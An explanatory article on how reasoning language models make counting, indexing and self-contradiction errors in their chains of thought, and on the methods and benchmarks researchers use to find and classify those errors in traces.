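# Counting, indexing and consistency errors in reasoning models, and how they are diagnosed from traces

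## How models reason in steps, and what a systematic error is

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Most current models write a series of intermediate steps before answering a hard question, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. The steps still contain mistakes, and some kinds recur. For example, a model may miscount the items in a list, take the item next to the one it needed, or write a line that contradicts an earlier one. A person or another model can often read the steps and find the line where the reasoning went wrong.

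The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic released AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Models of the same year still lose count of a row of identical items when they work without tools. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found that claude-fable-5 loses count at about 317 items.

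### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) describes how adjacent letters often merge into tokens of two to four letters. A model given the word "strawberry" therefore receives a few tokens rather than ten letters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

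These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes both formally. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it scores every position from which information can be taken, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a model that generates text, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. The other part, a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

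Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to what is already there. With x for the vector at one position, a layer computes

y = x + attention(x), and then new x = y + feedforward(y).

Researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream. Earlier layers pass results to later ones through it, and people looking for a count inside a model usually look there.

A forward pass is one run through all of the model's layers. At the end of the pass, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token, appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. It generates everything it writes, including its reasoning, by repeating this process.

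### The chain of thought and the reasoning model

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. At first, people obtained one by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt, or by putting a few worked examples before the question. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without such prompting. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

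OpenAI's o1 (2024) showed how well this could work, but OpenAI did not publish the model's chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek made those of its model DeepSeek-R1 public, and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied their structure in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. A typical trace (the recorded text of a chain of thought on one problem) states the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then goes back over that answer, often several times, with openings such as "wait" or "alternatively". Many of these passages re-examine the same version of the problem, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. They found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 model and a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

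DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a preliminary version of R1, with rewards for the accuracy and format of its output. These rewards don't require every step to be true, so a trace with a false intermediate step can receive as high a reward as a flawless one if its final answer is correct.

### Why writing the steps down helps

A forward pass does a fixed amount of sequential work. In a 60-layer model, for example, a result can go through 60 successive transformations before the model produces the next token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but this helps little when each operation needs the result of the one before it.

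Written steps get around the limit, and Zhang and colleagues describe how this works for a counter. The model computes the new total in its internal vectors and writes it as a token. On the next forward pass, the token enters at the bottom of the stack and becomes a vector again, which the model can add to. The text serves as memory outside the network, but Dai and Fan point out that a chain of thought carries only values that can be named and found again. A note that reads "total 1 after plum" is easy to match to a list with one plum in it. The plum is an anchor, a distinct piece of the input that shows where the note belongs. A row of a hundred identical items has no such anchor.

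*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines in theory how transformers handle two school tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. If the number of layers is fixed, some problems will be too long for the network to answer directly, even if its width grows as any polynomial in the size of the problem. But for any length of arithmetic expression, there is a five-layer transformer, with a width that does not depend on the length, that writes out a correct solution step by step. For equations, four layers are enough. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to "effective depth". Each written token is fed back into the first layer, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of tokens written.

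How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length n:

| Written steps allowed | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| On the order of log n | Little or nothing more |
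| On the order of n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, and some problems beyond that |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

Their proof for the finite-state machine also shows what each written step must do. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. The transformer imitates it by writing down the state after each symbol. At each step, attention fetches the next input symbol, and a feed-forward network uses that symbol and the state just written to look up the new state. The fetch is always exact in the proof, but training does not guarantee this. If a trained model's attention lands one position away, the step goes wrong even though the model applied the correct rule.

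These are theorems about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use attention that gives equal weight to a chosen set of positions and none to the rest, numerical precision that grows with the length of the text, and a slightly modified normalisation step. The claims that a model *cannot* do something without written steps also rest on unproved assumptions about complexity classes, mainly that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the weaker question, whether TC⁰ differs from all of polynomial time, as open. VP ≠ VNP was proved that November, but Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

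The gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns is larger. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their positive results do not show that training will find the constructions. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than the ones in training. These results are encouraging for narrow tasks but are weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

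Complexity theory places counting among the easier problems for transformers. Circuits in TC⁰ may contain gates that take a majority vote over all their inputs, which is a form of counting, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that idealised transformers can handle counting conditions in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues accept that a transformer with hand-set weights could count, but report that ordinary training does not find such weights. The complexity results therefore do not explain why a model miscounts a list. Dai and Fan state that no theorem predicts or forbids counting at any given length in deployed models, so the only way to find out whether a model can do it is to measure.

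### Three errors on one short list

In the list "pear, fig, plum, lime, fig, date, fig", how many figs are there, and which item is two places after the second fig?

| Item | pear | fig | plum | lime | fig | date | fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, counting from 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Position, counting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

There are three figs. The second is the fifth item, so the item two places after it is the seventh, which is also a fig.

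To get this right in steps a model has to carry some values from each line to the next: the total so far, its place in the list, and anything it has already established. Together these values are the running state, and each of the invented traces below damages a different part of it. In this one an item goes missing:

> 1. pear, total 0; fig, total 1; plum, total 1; lime, total 1.
> 2. date, total 1; fig, total 2.
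> 3. There are 2 figs.
> 4. The list has 7 items, so 7 − 2 = 5 of them are other fruit.

Step 2 starts at "date" and skips "fig", the fifth item. The additions are all correct, but the total is wrong because the model lost track of its position in the list.

An index error is the use of a wrong position in a sequence, or of the item that belongs to another position. When the count or position is wrong by exactly one, it is an off-by-one error, and a common source is the existence of two numbering conventions. People count from 1, while many programming languages count from 0:

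> 1. Counting from 0, the figs are at positions 1, 4 and 6.
> 2. The second fig is at position 4, and 4 + 2 = 6.
> 3. Position 6 holds the sixth item, which is date.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 treats a position counted from 0 as if it were counted from 1. Research papers also mix the two conventions. Merrill and Sabharwal switch from one to the other within their paper. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, numbers the steps from 0, so a model that correctly identifies the third step but answers "3" instead of "2" gets no credit.

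The last trace contradicts itself:

> 1. The figs are at positions 2, 5 and 7, counting from 1.
> 2. The second fig is at position 5, so the wanted item is at position 7.
> 3. The last fig is at position 5, so position 7 holds some other fruit.

Step 3 contradicts step 1, so it is an unsupported deduction, meaning a step that conflicts with what the trace has already established or does not follow from it. A reader could notice the contradiction without seeing the list, but would not know which step to believe. Finding the missed fig and the misread position requires checking the trace against the list.

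### First errors and inherited errors

In the trace with the missing fig, steps 2, 3 and 4 are all false, but only step 2 introduces a mistake. It is the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step in the trace. Steps 3 and 4 contain inherited errors. The subtraction in step 4, for example, is correct but uses a number that was already wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives a similar case from logic, in which one step drops a pair of brackets and the later steps correctly evaluate the wrong expression.

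The first error in a trace need not be the cause of the wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that contains a false claim about the problem, the relevant mathematics or physics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning, even if later steps correct it. In the paper's example, the first error is in step 2, where a physics solution uses a height of 2R instead of the given R, even though an unrelated mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

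An error also may not become visible in the step where it was made. This difficulty is central to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). Suppose the fig trace went on to list the figs at positions 2, 5 and 7. A reader would notice the contradiction with "there are 2 figs" at that line, even though the line itself is correct.

Studies also differ on how to mark the steps that follow a first error. Hard2Verify counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong if it uses the false claim to get further, but not if it only restates the situation. The same trace can therefore have a different number of errors under different marking rules.

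### Systematic errors and random slips

A model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different traces on different runs. Occasionally the draw produces a wrong number. This is a random slip, which can appear anywhere in the trace and which another run will probably not repeat.

A systematic error recurs in a predictable form under known conditions. Dai and Fan's counting records contain both systematic errors and isolated slips. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip at a length the model otherwise handled. Past a certain length, the models rarely gave exact answers, and their errors followed patterns. Some models were off by exactly one hundred, and many answers were round numbers. Treating the first wrong answer as the model's limit would have put the limit in the wrong place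 in nearly every measurement.

A single trace cannot show whether an error is a slip or systematic. The usual test is to repeat the question, then change one condition at a time, such as the length of the list, the symbol to be counted or the numbering convention, and check whether the error changes with it. Taking the most common answer from several runs removes most slips but does little against a systematic error, because the runs may all give the same wrong answer.

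The same wrong answer can also have different causes. In the fig problem, a model will answer "date" if it confuses the two numbering conventions or if it counts the second fig itself as the first of the two places. If it answered "date" in nineteen runs out of twenty, the error would be systematic, but we could not tell from the answers alone which mistake caused it. We might be able to tell from the traces, to the extent that they reflect what the model computed.

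## Finding and classifying the errors in a trace

To diagnose a failed trace, researchers must find the step where the reasoning went wrong and classify the error. They may use a program to check the trace against the correct values, read the trace themselves, ask another model to judge it, or look for patterns in the wording. Each method suits different tasks and misses different errors.

### Checking steps against a program

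If a task follows fixed rules, a program can compute the correct value at every intermediate step. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a benchmark built from 426 programming-contest functions. A language model rewrote each function as plain English instructions, which other models then had to follow on given inputs without writing or running code. The functions also contain extra variables, called state trackers, that record details such as how many times a loop ran. A model succeeds only if both its final outputs and its tracker values match the program's.

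Checking the trackers catches mistakes that checking the outputs alone would miss. In 2025 GPT-5 gave the right outputs for 93% of the functions, but got both the outputs and the trackers right for only 85%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 78% and 57%. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a model can reach the right output by a different route from the one in the instructions. A few may be due to faulty instructions. Five of the co-authors compared the instructions with the code and judged 97% of them to be complete and correct. A tracker also holds only a total for the whole run, so it can show that a model made 11 passes through a loop instead of 12, but not which pass it left out.

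To find the faulty step, one has to compare values line by line, and there are two ways to do it. Let s be the true state after a given step, w the state the model wrote, w′ the state it wrote one step earlier, and f the rule that leads from one state to the next. The step is false if w ≠ s. It contains a new error if w ≠ f(w′), that is, if the rule, applied to the model's own earlier values, gives something else. For the list "pear, fig, plum, lime, fig, date, fig", the trace that skipped the second fig comes out like this:

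| What the model wrote | Correct value | What follows from the model's previous line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| lime, total 1 | lime, total 1 | lime, total 1 | none |
| date, total 1 | fig, total 2 | fig, total 2 | new |
| fig, total 2 | date, total 2 | fig, total 2 | inherited |
| 2 figs in all | 3 figs | 2 figs | inherited |
| 5 other fruit | 4 other fruit | 5 other fruit | inherited |

Four lines differ from the correct values, but only one, the first error, doesn't follow from the model's previous line. Comparing a trace with the correct values can also miss mistakes. If the model had skipped the second fig and then counted the date as a fig, it would have reached the correct total of 3, so checking the total would not have revealed either mistake.

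The second comparison requires a program that can read the model's state from its text. This is easy when the trace is a neat list of totals and hard when it is ordinary prose. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, use a language model to do this. It splits the trace into sentences, identifies the earlier sentences each one relies on, and translates them into logical formulas. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks whether each step follows from its stated premises. A separate module checks factual claims by searching the web.

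In their example, a trace states that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get the years since the launch. The subtraction follows from the premise, so the solver should accept it. The mistake is in the date, which should be 1990, and only the factual check can find it. If the language model links a step to the wrong premises or mistranslates it, the solver's result is correct for the input it received but not necessarily for the step in the trace. The factual check also flags a claim for the user to judge when its sources conflict or when it finds none.

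### Reading and sorting failed traces

An automatic check can show that a value is wrong, but usually not how the model arrived at it. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, looked for the reasons by reading the traces. They asked four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) to predict the output of 427 Python programs. Each program had twelve inputs: five ordinary, five at the limits of what the program allows and two invalid. The models succeeded on 85% to 98% of the cases, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

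Three of the authors labelled the failures independently, and three others reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by discussion. For each trace, they recorded the program statement where the reasoning first departed from the real execution and why the trace as a whole failed. About half of these departures came at simple statements such as assignments and arithmetic. The authors then grouped similar failures into nine categories. The counts below are sums of the paper's figures for all four models on the valid inputs.

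| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Counting a list of 100 items as 96 |
| Indexing | 127 | Taking the wrong part of a list |
| Misreported output | 116 | Working out "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 99 | Treating 2639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | Mistaking the length of the input |
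| Control flow | 89 | Judging a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving a wrong result for Python's MD5 hash function |
| Hallucination | 34 | Reporting a time-out that does not happen |

Computation errors make up nearly half of the total. They include miscounts as well as mistakes in arithmetic, rounding and converting numbers to binary, so the figure of 670 is a poor measure of counting errors alone. Control-flow errors rank second in the paper's summary but seventh in its table.

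Similar errors can end up in different categories. In one trace, Gemini wrongly treated two neighbouring characters of a string as the same, and the authors called this an indexing error. In another, it wrongly judged two neighbouring characters to be equal, and they called this a control-flow error because the comparison was the condition of an "if" statement. The model may have made the same mistake both times. The paper doesn't report how often the labellers agreed before they discussed their choices, so it is hard to know how many errors could have fit more than one category.

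A later experiment gives some idea of how well computation errors, the largest category, explain the failures. Researchers corrected the miscalculated value in 439 traces with such errors and let the model continue. It still got the answer wrong in 181 of them, sometimes because it failed to use the corrected value and sometimes because it made a different mistake, such as mishandling a loop.

Abdollahi and colleagues read only traces that ended in a wrong output. Their counts therefore omit errors in traces that ended in a correct one, such as two mistakes that cancel out or one that does not affect the result.

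### Asking a model to judge each step

People read slowly, and a single trace can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers can use models to look for errors. A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Its training labels may come from people who marked steps as right or wrong, or from an automatic procedure that restarts the solution from a given step many times and records how often it reaches the right answer. Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose model to list the faulty steps and explain what is wrong with each.

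Both kinds of judge need a trace already split into steps. Most studies split at every blank line, which can break a calculation or a piece of code in the middle. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) split only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. They point out that the number of errors per step depends on how finely the trace is split.

Several benchmarks measure how well such judges work. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, but the benchmark has become less useful for testing the best models. Wang and colleagues chose not to use it in 2026, partly because its problems have been public for years and judges may have seen them in training. They also consider two of its difficulty levels nearly solved. Its solutions are also short, averaging about 760 tokens even at olympiad level, compared with about 2,000 in Hard2Verify.

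Wang and colleagues instead used Hard2Verify, with 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and DeltaBench, with 1,236 long traces from mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. These benchmarks ask for every faulty step or section, not just the first. The score is balanced F1. If R is the share of faulty steps that the judge flags and S is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone, then

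balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S).

A judge that flags everything gets zero, as does one that flags nothing.

By this measure, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on Hard2Verify in mid-2026. The next best single model, Anthropic's opus-4.6, scored 73.7, and the open-weight models scored between about 50 and 70. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 35 to 60 for the strongest process reward models in the original Hard2Verify tests. On DeltaBench, gpt-5.4 scored only 61.8, and of the sections it flagged, human annotators had marked only 17% as faulty or useless. Some of the other flags may be real errors that the annotators missed, but even a very good judge's flags need checking on long traces.

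Neither score shows how well a model finds first errors. Hard2Verify also marks inherited errors as wrong, so a judge that reports only the original mistake loses marks for each inherited error.

Judges also miss different errors each time they run. In Wang and colleagues' system, several "jurors" first list faulty steps independently. A moderator that sees neither the problem nor the trace then leads a discussion between them and writes the final list. Three copies of the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 67 to 69 separately and 82.3 together. The share of faulty steps they found rose from about 54% to 79%, with slightly more false alarms. Since the jurors were identical, each must have missed many errors by chance that another run could catch. A majority vote removed most of this benefit, because two jurors often did not flag exactly the same step.

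The jury also read traces that ended in correct answers, which Abdollahi and colleagues left out. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it found an average of 0.99 defects in the model nemotron-3-super's traces with correct answers and 4.86 in those with wrong answers. Some of the defects in the traces with correct answers are probably false alarms, since nobody checked the jury's descriptions against human judgments. The benchmarks test only whether a judge identifies the right step, so a judge can score well while giving a wrong explanation.

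### Surface signals

One can also look for signs of possible errors without deciding whether any statement is true. The model may repeat itself, go back on earlier work, or change direction with words such as "alternatively". Another signal is token confidence, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. These signals take little compute and can be used even if the trace doesn't accurately describe the model's reasoning.

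Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tested several of them on logic formulas. The model had to decide whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy every clause of a formula. A solver supplied the right answer, and text-matching rules labelled each sentence in the trace as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking, finishing or something else. Sourav and Balwani used the order of the labels to calculate, for example, how often a trace returned to a recent pattern and how predictable the next kind of sentence was.

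One study compared 105 wrong traces by Llama3-8B with correct traces by Qwen3-14B on the same formulas and prompts. The wrong traces were about half as long and more repetitive, and they moved to an answer earlier, after 77% of the text rather than 90%. They did not mention noticeably fewer of the formulas' clauses. Some of these differences come from the models' writing styles. In a comparison with the larger Llama3-70B, Llama3-8B's wrong traces were still more repetitive and less varied, but the differences in length and amount of verification did not recur. When right and wrong traces came from the same model, only backtracking was consistently more common in the wrong ones.

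The signals also worked unevenly as early warnings. A detector tuned to each model flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer appeared, typically 23 sentences ahead. For Llama3-70B it flagged only 35.7%, with a median warning of zero sentences. All of these models are older and fairly small. A detector of this kind can also only suggest that something in the trace has gone wrong, without identifying the faulty step.

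### Tracking the state of the reasoning

The wording of a step often doesn't show whether it is a mistake. "Let me try the other case" is sensible after the model has ruled out the first case but premature before then. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records what a trace has established before each step and judges the step against that record. The paper applies this method to three kinds of puzzle: using clues to work out who lives in which house (ZebraLogic), combining four numbers to make 24 (the 24 Game), and planning a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks between stacks (PlanBench).

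ARBOR works in three stages. First, a language model called the parser labels what each step does. The step may derive a result, assume a hypothesis, verify a result, reject one, commit to an answer, restate something already known, or do none of these. The parser also rewrites the step's content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact.

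An ordinary program, called the engine, then builds a tree from these labels. Each node holds an intermediate result and everything established on the way to it. The engine opens a branch for each new hypothesis and closes it if the hypothesis is rejected. It can also test whether a derived result follows from the facts at its node, whether a correct solution is still reachable from there, and whether a final answer is right.

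Finally, eleven fixed rules compare each step with the tree. They fall into three groups:

- Four rules detect repetition, such as deriving a result again or verifying it when nothing has changed.
- Three detect what the authors call underthinking. The model abandons a hypothesis or subgoal that could still have worked, or goes on searching when it already has a correct solution.
- Four detect unsupported deductions. The model derives something its established results do not permit, rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason, records a false result for a check, or commits to an answer that its own results or the task contradict.

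In one of the paper's examples, a ZebraLogic trace by Qwen3-8B, step 66 splits the puzzle into two cases. Step 86 abandons the second case, although it could still lead to the solution, and steps 87 and 88 repeat a derivation from step 68. Step 90 then contradicts the assumption behind the first case. Step 112 correctly rules that case out, and step 113 moves on. A search for switching words flags both steps 86 and 113, although only step 86 is a mistake. A process reward model does not flag the contradiction at step 90, but it does flag step 112, which corrects it.

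ARBOR combines the two comparisons from the fig example. It uses the true solution to decide whether a hypothesis could still succeed, and what the model had established to judge a derivation or the result of a check. Suppose a model wrongly records that a block has nothing on top of it, and later "confirms" that the block is free to move. The confirmation agrees with the model's own record, so ARBOR attributes the error to the earlier step and does not count the confirmation as a false verdict.

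To test the method, four researchers in natural language processing read flagged steps in context and decided whether each one showed the failure it was flagged for. Precision is the share of a method's flags that they confirmed. Recall is the share of all confirmed failures of a given type that the method had flagged.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
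| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| | Token confidence | 11% | 11% |
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| | Similarity between nearby sentences | 62% | 45% |
| | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
| Abandoning a workable line | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Switching words | 27% | 62% |
| Searching on after a correct solution | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundant text after the answer | 11% | 13% |

ARBOR's advantage is large for unsupported deductions and for searches that continue after a correct solution, but small or absent for repetition and abandoned lines of reasoning. Comparing nearby sentences finds repetition about as well as ARBOR's tree does, partly because the readers also counted some restatements that ARBOR does not treat as repetition. The readers were not convinced by two thirds of the abandoned lines that ARBOR flagged, though they often could not tell from the text whether a line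 was still workable. About half of the steps with switching words left a branch that could no longer succeed, so penalising those words would also discourage justified changes of direction.

The 9% for the process reward model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a small model built for mathematics, which Li and colleagues used on puzzles of a different kind. To match the amount of text that ARBOR flagged, they flagged only the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps, which limited the recall the model could reach. Its low precision is harder to explain this way, but the test does not show how a larger or more general reward model would do.

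ARBOR's 80% recall probably overestimates the share of unsupported deductions it finds. It flagged 35 of the 44 confirmed failures, but those 44 came only from steps that at least one method had flagged, so the calculation leaves out any error that every method missed. Only one reader checked each step, so agreement between readers is unknown.

In a separate test that did not rely on human judgments, Li and colleagues used the number of each type of failure per 100 steps to predict whether a trace had ended in a wrong answer. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. ARBOR's counts reached 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the five surface and reward-model signals together. Nearly all of the advantage came from the 24 Game (0.92 against 0.79). The two approaches tied on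 PlanBench, and ARBOR did worse on ZebraLogic, where the comparison included only 82 wrong answers.

The results also depend on the parser, which agreed with the reference labels at least 89% of the time on each task, on a measure that ignores differences that don't affect the tree. But the authors developed the parser on the same traces, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower. The detailed results concern Qwen3-8B, and the parser would need retuning for another family of models. The engine needs a finite puzzle with checkable answers, so it could not decide whether an unfinished line of argument in a mathematical proof could still work.

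### Why the taxonomies disagree

After finding the errors, researchers usually report the share of each type, which depends on the categories and the rules for assigning them. For example, *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which counters called tokens (unrelated to text tokens) move between places according to fixed rules. Moving them is called firing a transition. One task asks how many different arrangements of tokens the net can reach within a given number of firings.

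A model can miscount in such a task in two ways. It may put the wrong number of tokens in a place after a firing, or it may track every arrangement correctly and then count the arrangements wrongly. PetriBench treats the first as an error in "transition semantics" and the second as one in "solution aggregation". Other studies draw the line elsewhere:

| Study | Who assigned the labels | What a label covers | Where a miscount goes |
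|---|---|---|---|
| Abdollahi and colleagues | People | The main reason a trace failed | Computation error |
| Koussios and colleagues, PetriBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | The earliest failure in a trace | Solution aggregation, or transition semantics for a running token count |
| Zhang and colleagues, LogicIF | GPT-4.1 | A failed test case, in overlapping categories | State tracking, or control flow for the number of passes through a loop |
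| Wang and colleagues, Reasoning Jury | A language model | Each defect in a trace | Combinatorial reasoning for double-counting, or computation for a wrong calculation |
| Li and colleagues, ARBOR | A parser and fixed rules | Each step that breaks a rule | No category of its own; a false count would be an unsupported deduction |

A low share of "state tracking" errors in one study does not conflict with a high share of "computation" errors in another, because the same miscounted list could be classified as either.

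Labelling only the earliest failure also makes mistakes that tend to happen late in a solution look rarer than they are. Suppose that, out of 100 failed PetriBench traces, 60 contain a wrong firing and 70 contain a wrong final count, and that the firing comes first in the 30 that have both. Wrong counts are more common, but labelling only the earliest failure gives 60 wrong firings and 40 wrong counts. Fixing the early mistakes could then make the late ones seem to increase. However, the rule keeps a single mistake from being counted again at every later step it affects.

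How PetriBench sampled failures also affects its error shares. Koussios and colleagues took up to three failures for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and type of answer, for a total of 2,960. A combination with three failures therefore counts as much as one with fifty, so the shares don't measure how often each error occurs in use.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, assigned the labels with access to a solver. A person had condensed its first, more detailed list of failures into five categories, but people did not check all the labels. In support of the labels, the authors note that GPT-5.6 Sol never assigned errors about a net's general properties to tasks that do not involve such properties. This rules out one kind of labelling mistake but is a much weaker test than comparison with human labels. One finding bears directly on running state, though it depends on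 these labels. When models reasoned for longer, most kinds of failure became less common in the sample, but errors in carrying out the firings stayed about as frequent.

A model can also create the categories. Wang and colleagues gave a language model batches of defects found by the jury and told it to add a category only when a defect fitted none of the existing ones. The model then merged near-duplicates and assigned every defect to the final list of 8 categories and 56 subcategories. This avoids forcing the errors into a scheme that people chose in advance, but the first batches strongly influence the scheme. Wang and colleagues warn that another run can produce somewhat different labels and counts, and they offer the result as a demonstration, not a standard.

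Of the 3,384 defects classified under this scheme in nemotron-3-super's traces, 927 (27.4%) fell into the largest subcategory, "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise". Judging by its name, this subcategory consists largely of inherited errors, which PetriBench's rule would leave out. Removing the subcategory would raise the share of computation errors from 14% to 19%, even though the model's calculations would be the same.

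The ranking of error categories also depends on whether researchers count defects or flagged steps. Failures of output, such as an unfinished solution, rank fifth of the eight categories by number of defects but in the top two by number of flagged steps, because one defect can cover many steps. To compare how often two models miscount, researchers would have to label both models' traces with the same definition of a miscount, the same way of dividing steps and the same rule for inherited errors.

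## How counts go wrong

Researchers can avoid most of these problems of definition by setting a task in which the only possible mistake is a miscount. Dai and Fan showed models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The model needs no knowledge and no rule beyond adding one for each item, but it has to keep track of the running total because no single item shows it.

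### How the test works

The instructions tell the model to reply with only one whole number. It has no tools, so it cannot count the items with a program, but a reasoning model may write a chain of thought before its reply. The model may use up to 8,192 tokens in total. Dai and Fan tested every length from one item upward and marked each answer as exactly right or wrong. They allowed for up to 3,000 items but stopped once the model was clearly wrong more often than right.

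To find where the model loses count, they divide this record of right and wrong answers at some length and compare the accuracy on each side. Suppose that c₁ of the n₁ answers up to the cut are right, and c₂ of the n₂ answers beyond it. The two accuracy rates are p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂, and a cut qualifies only if p₁ > ½ > p₂. Its log-likelihood, which measures how well the two rates explain the record, is

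ℓ = c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the length up to which the model returns the exact count more often than not. It is the qualifying cut with the highest ℓ, and its two rates must also beat a single rate for the whole record by more than ln n, where n is the number of lengths tested.

In an invented record of 60 lengths, the model is right up to 40 items, except for a slip at 17, and wrong after that, except for a lucky answer at 50. Cutting at 40 gives 39 right answers out of 40 and then 1 out of 20, with a log-likelihood ℓ of −8.6. Using a single rate of 40 out of 60 for the whole record gives −38.2. The difference of 29.5 is far more than ln 60, about 4.1, so the capacity is 40. A cut just before the slip at 17 does not qualify, because 24 of the 44 answers beyond it are right.

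Near misses get no credit, so the test is hard to pass by guessing. Dai and Fan calculate that a model able to narrow each count to four equally likely values would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting more than half of 49 lengths right.

### Where models lose count

Models rarely miscount short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy, and the 9-billion-parameter version made no mistakes.

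Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 296 measurements. In 256 of these, wrong answers showed where the model lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The other 40 measurements give only lower bounds on capacity, mostly because the model used up its tokens.

Among the more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518 items, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Grok 4.6 reached 226. GPT-5.6 Sol lost count at about 95, Qwen3.8-Max at 70 and Kimi K3 at just over 50. The catalogue runs to mid-2026 and does not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

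Newer models are not reliably better at counting. The median counting capacity was 35 items for the four models released in 2023, 27 for those from 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same years, the median context window grew about 80-fold, to a million tokens. Some product lines got worse. Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 620 items, Opus 4.7 about 157, and Opus 4.8 between 109 and 133, depending on whether reasoning was on. Anthropic charged the same price for all three, so Dai and Fan doubt that it had switched to a smaller model.

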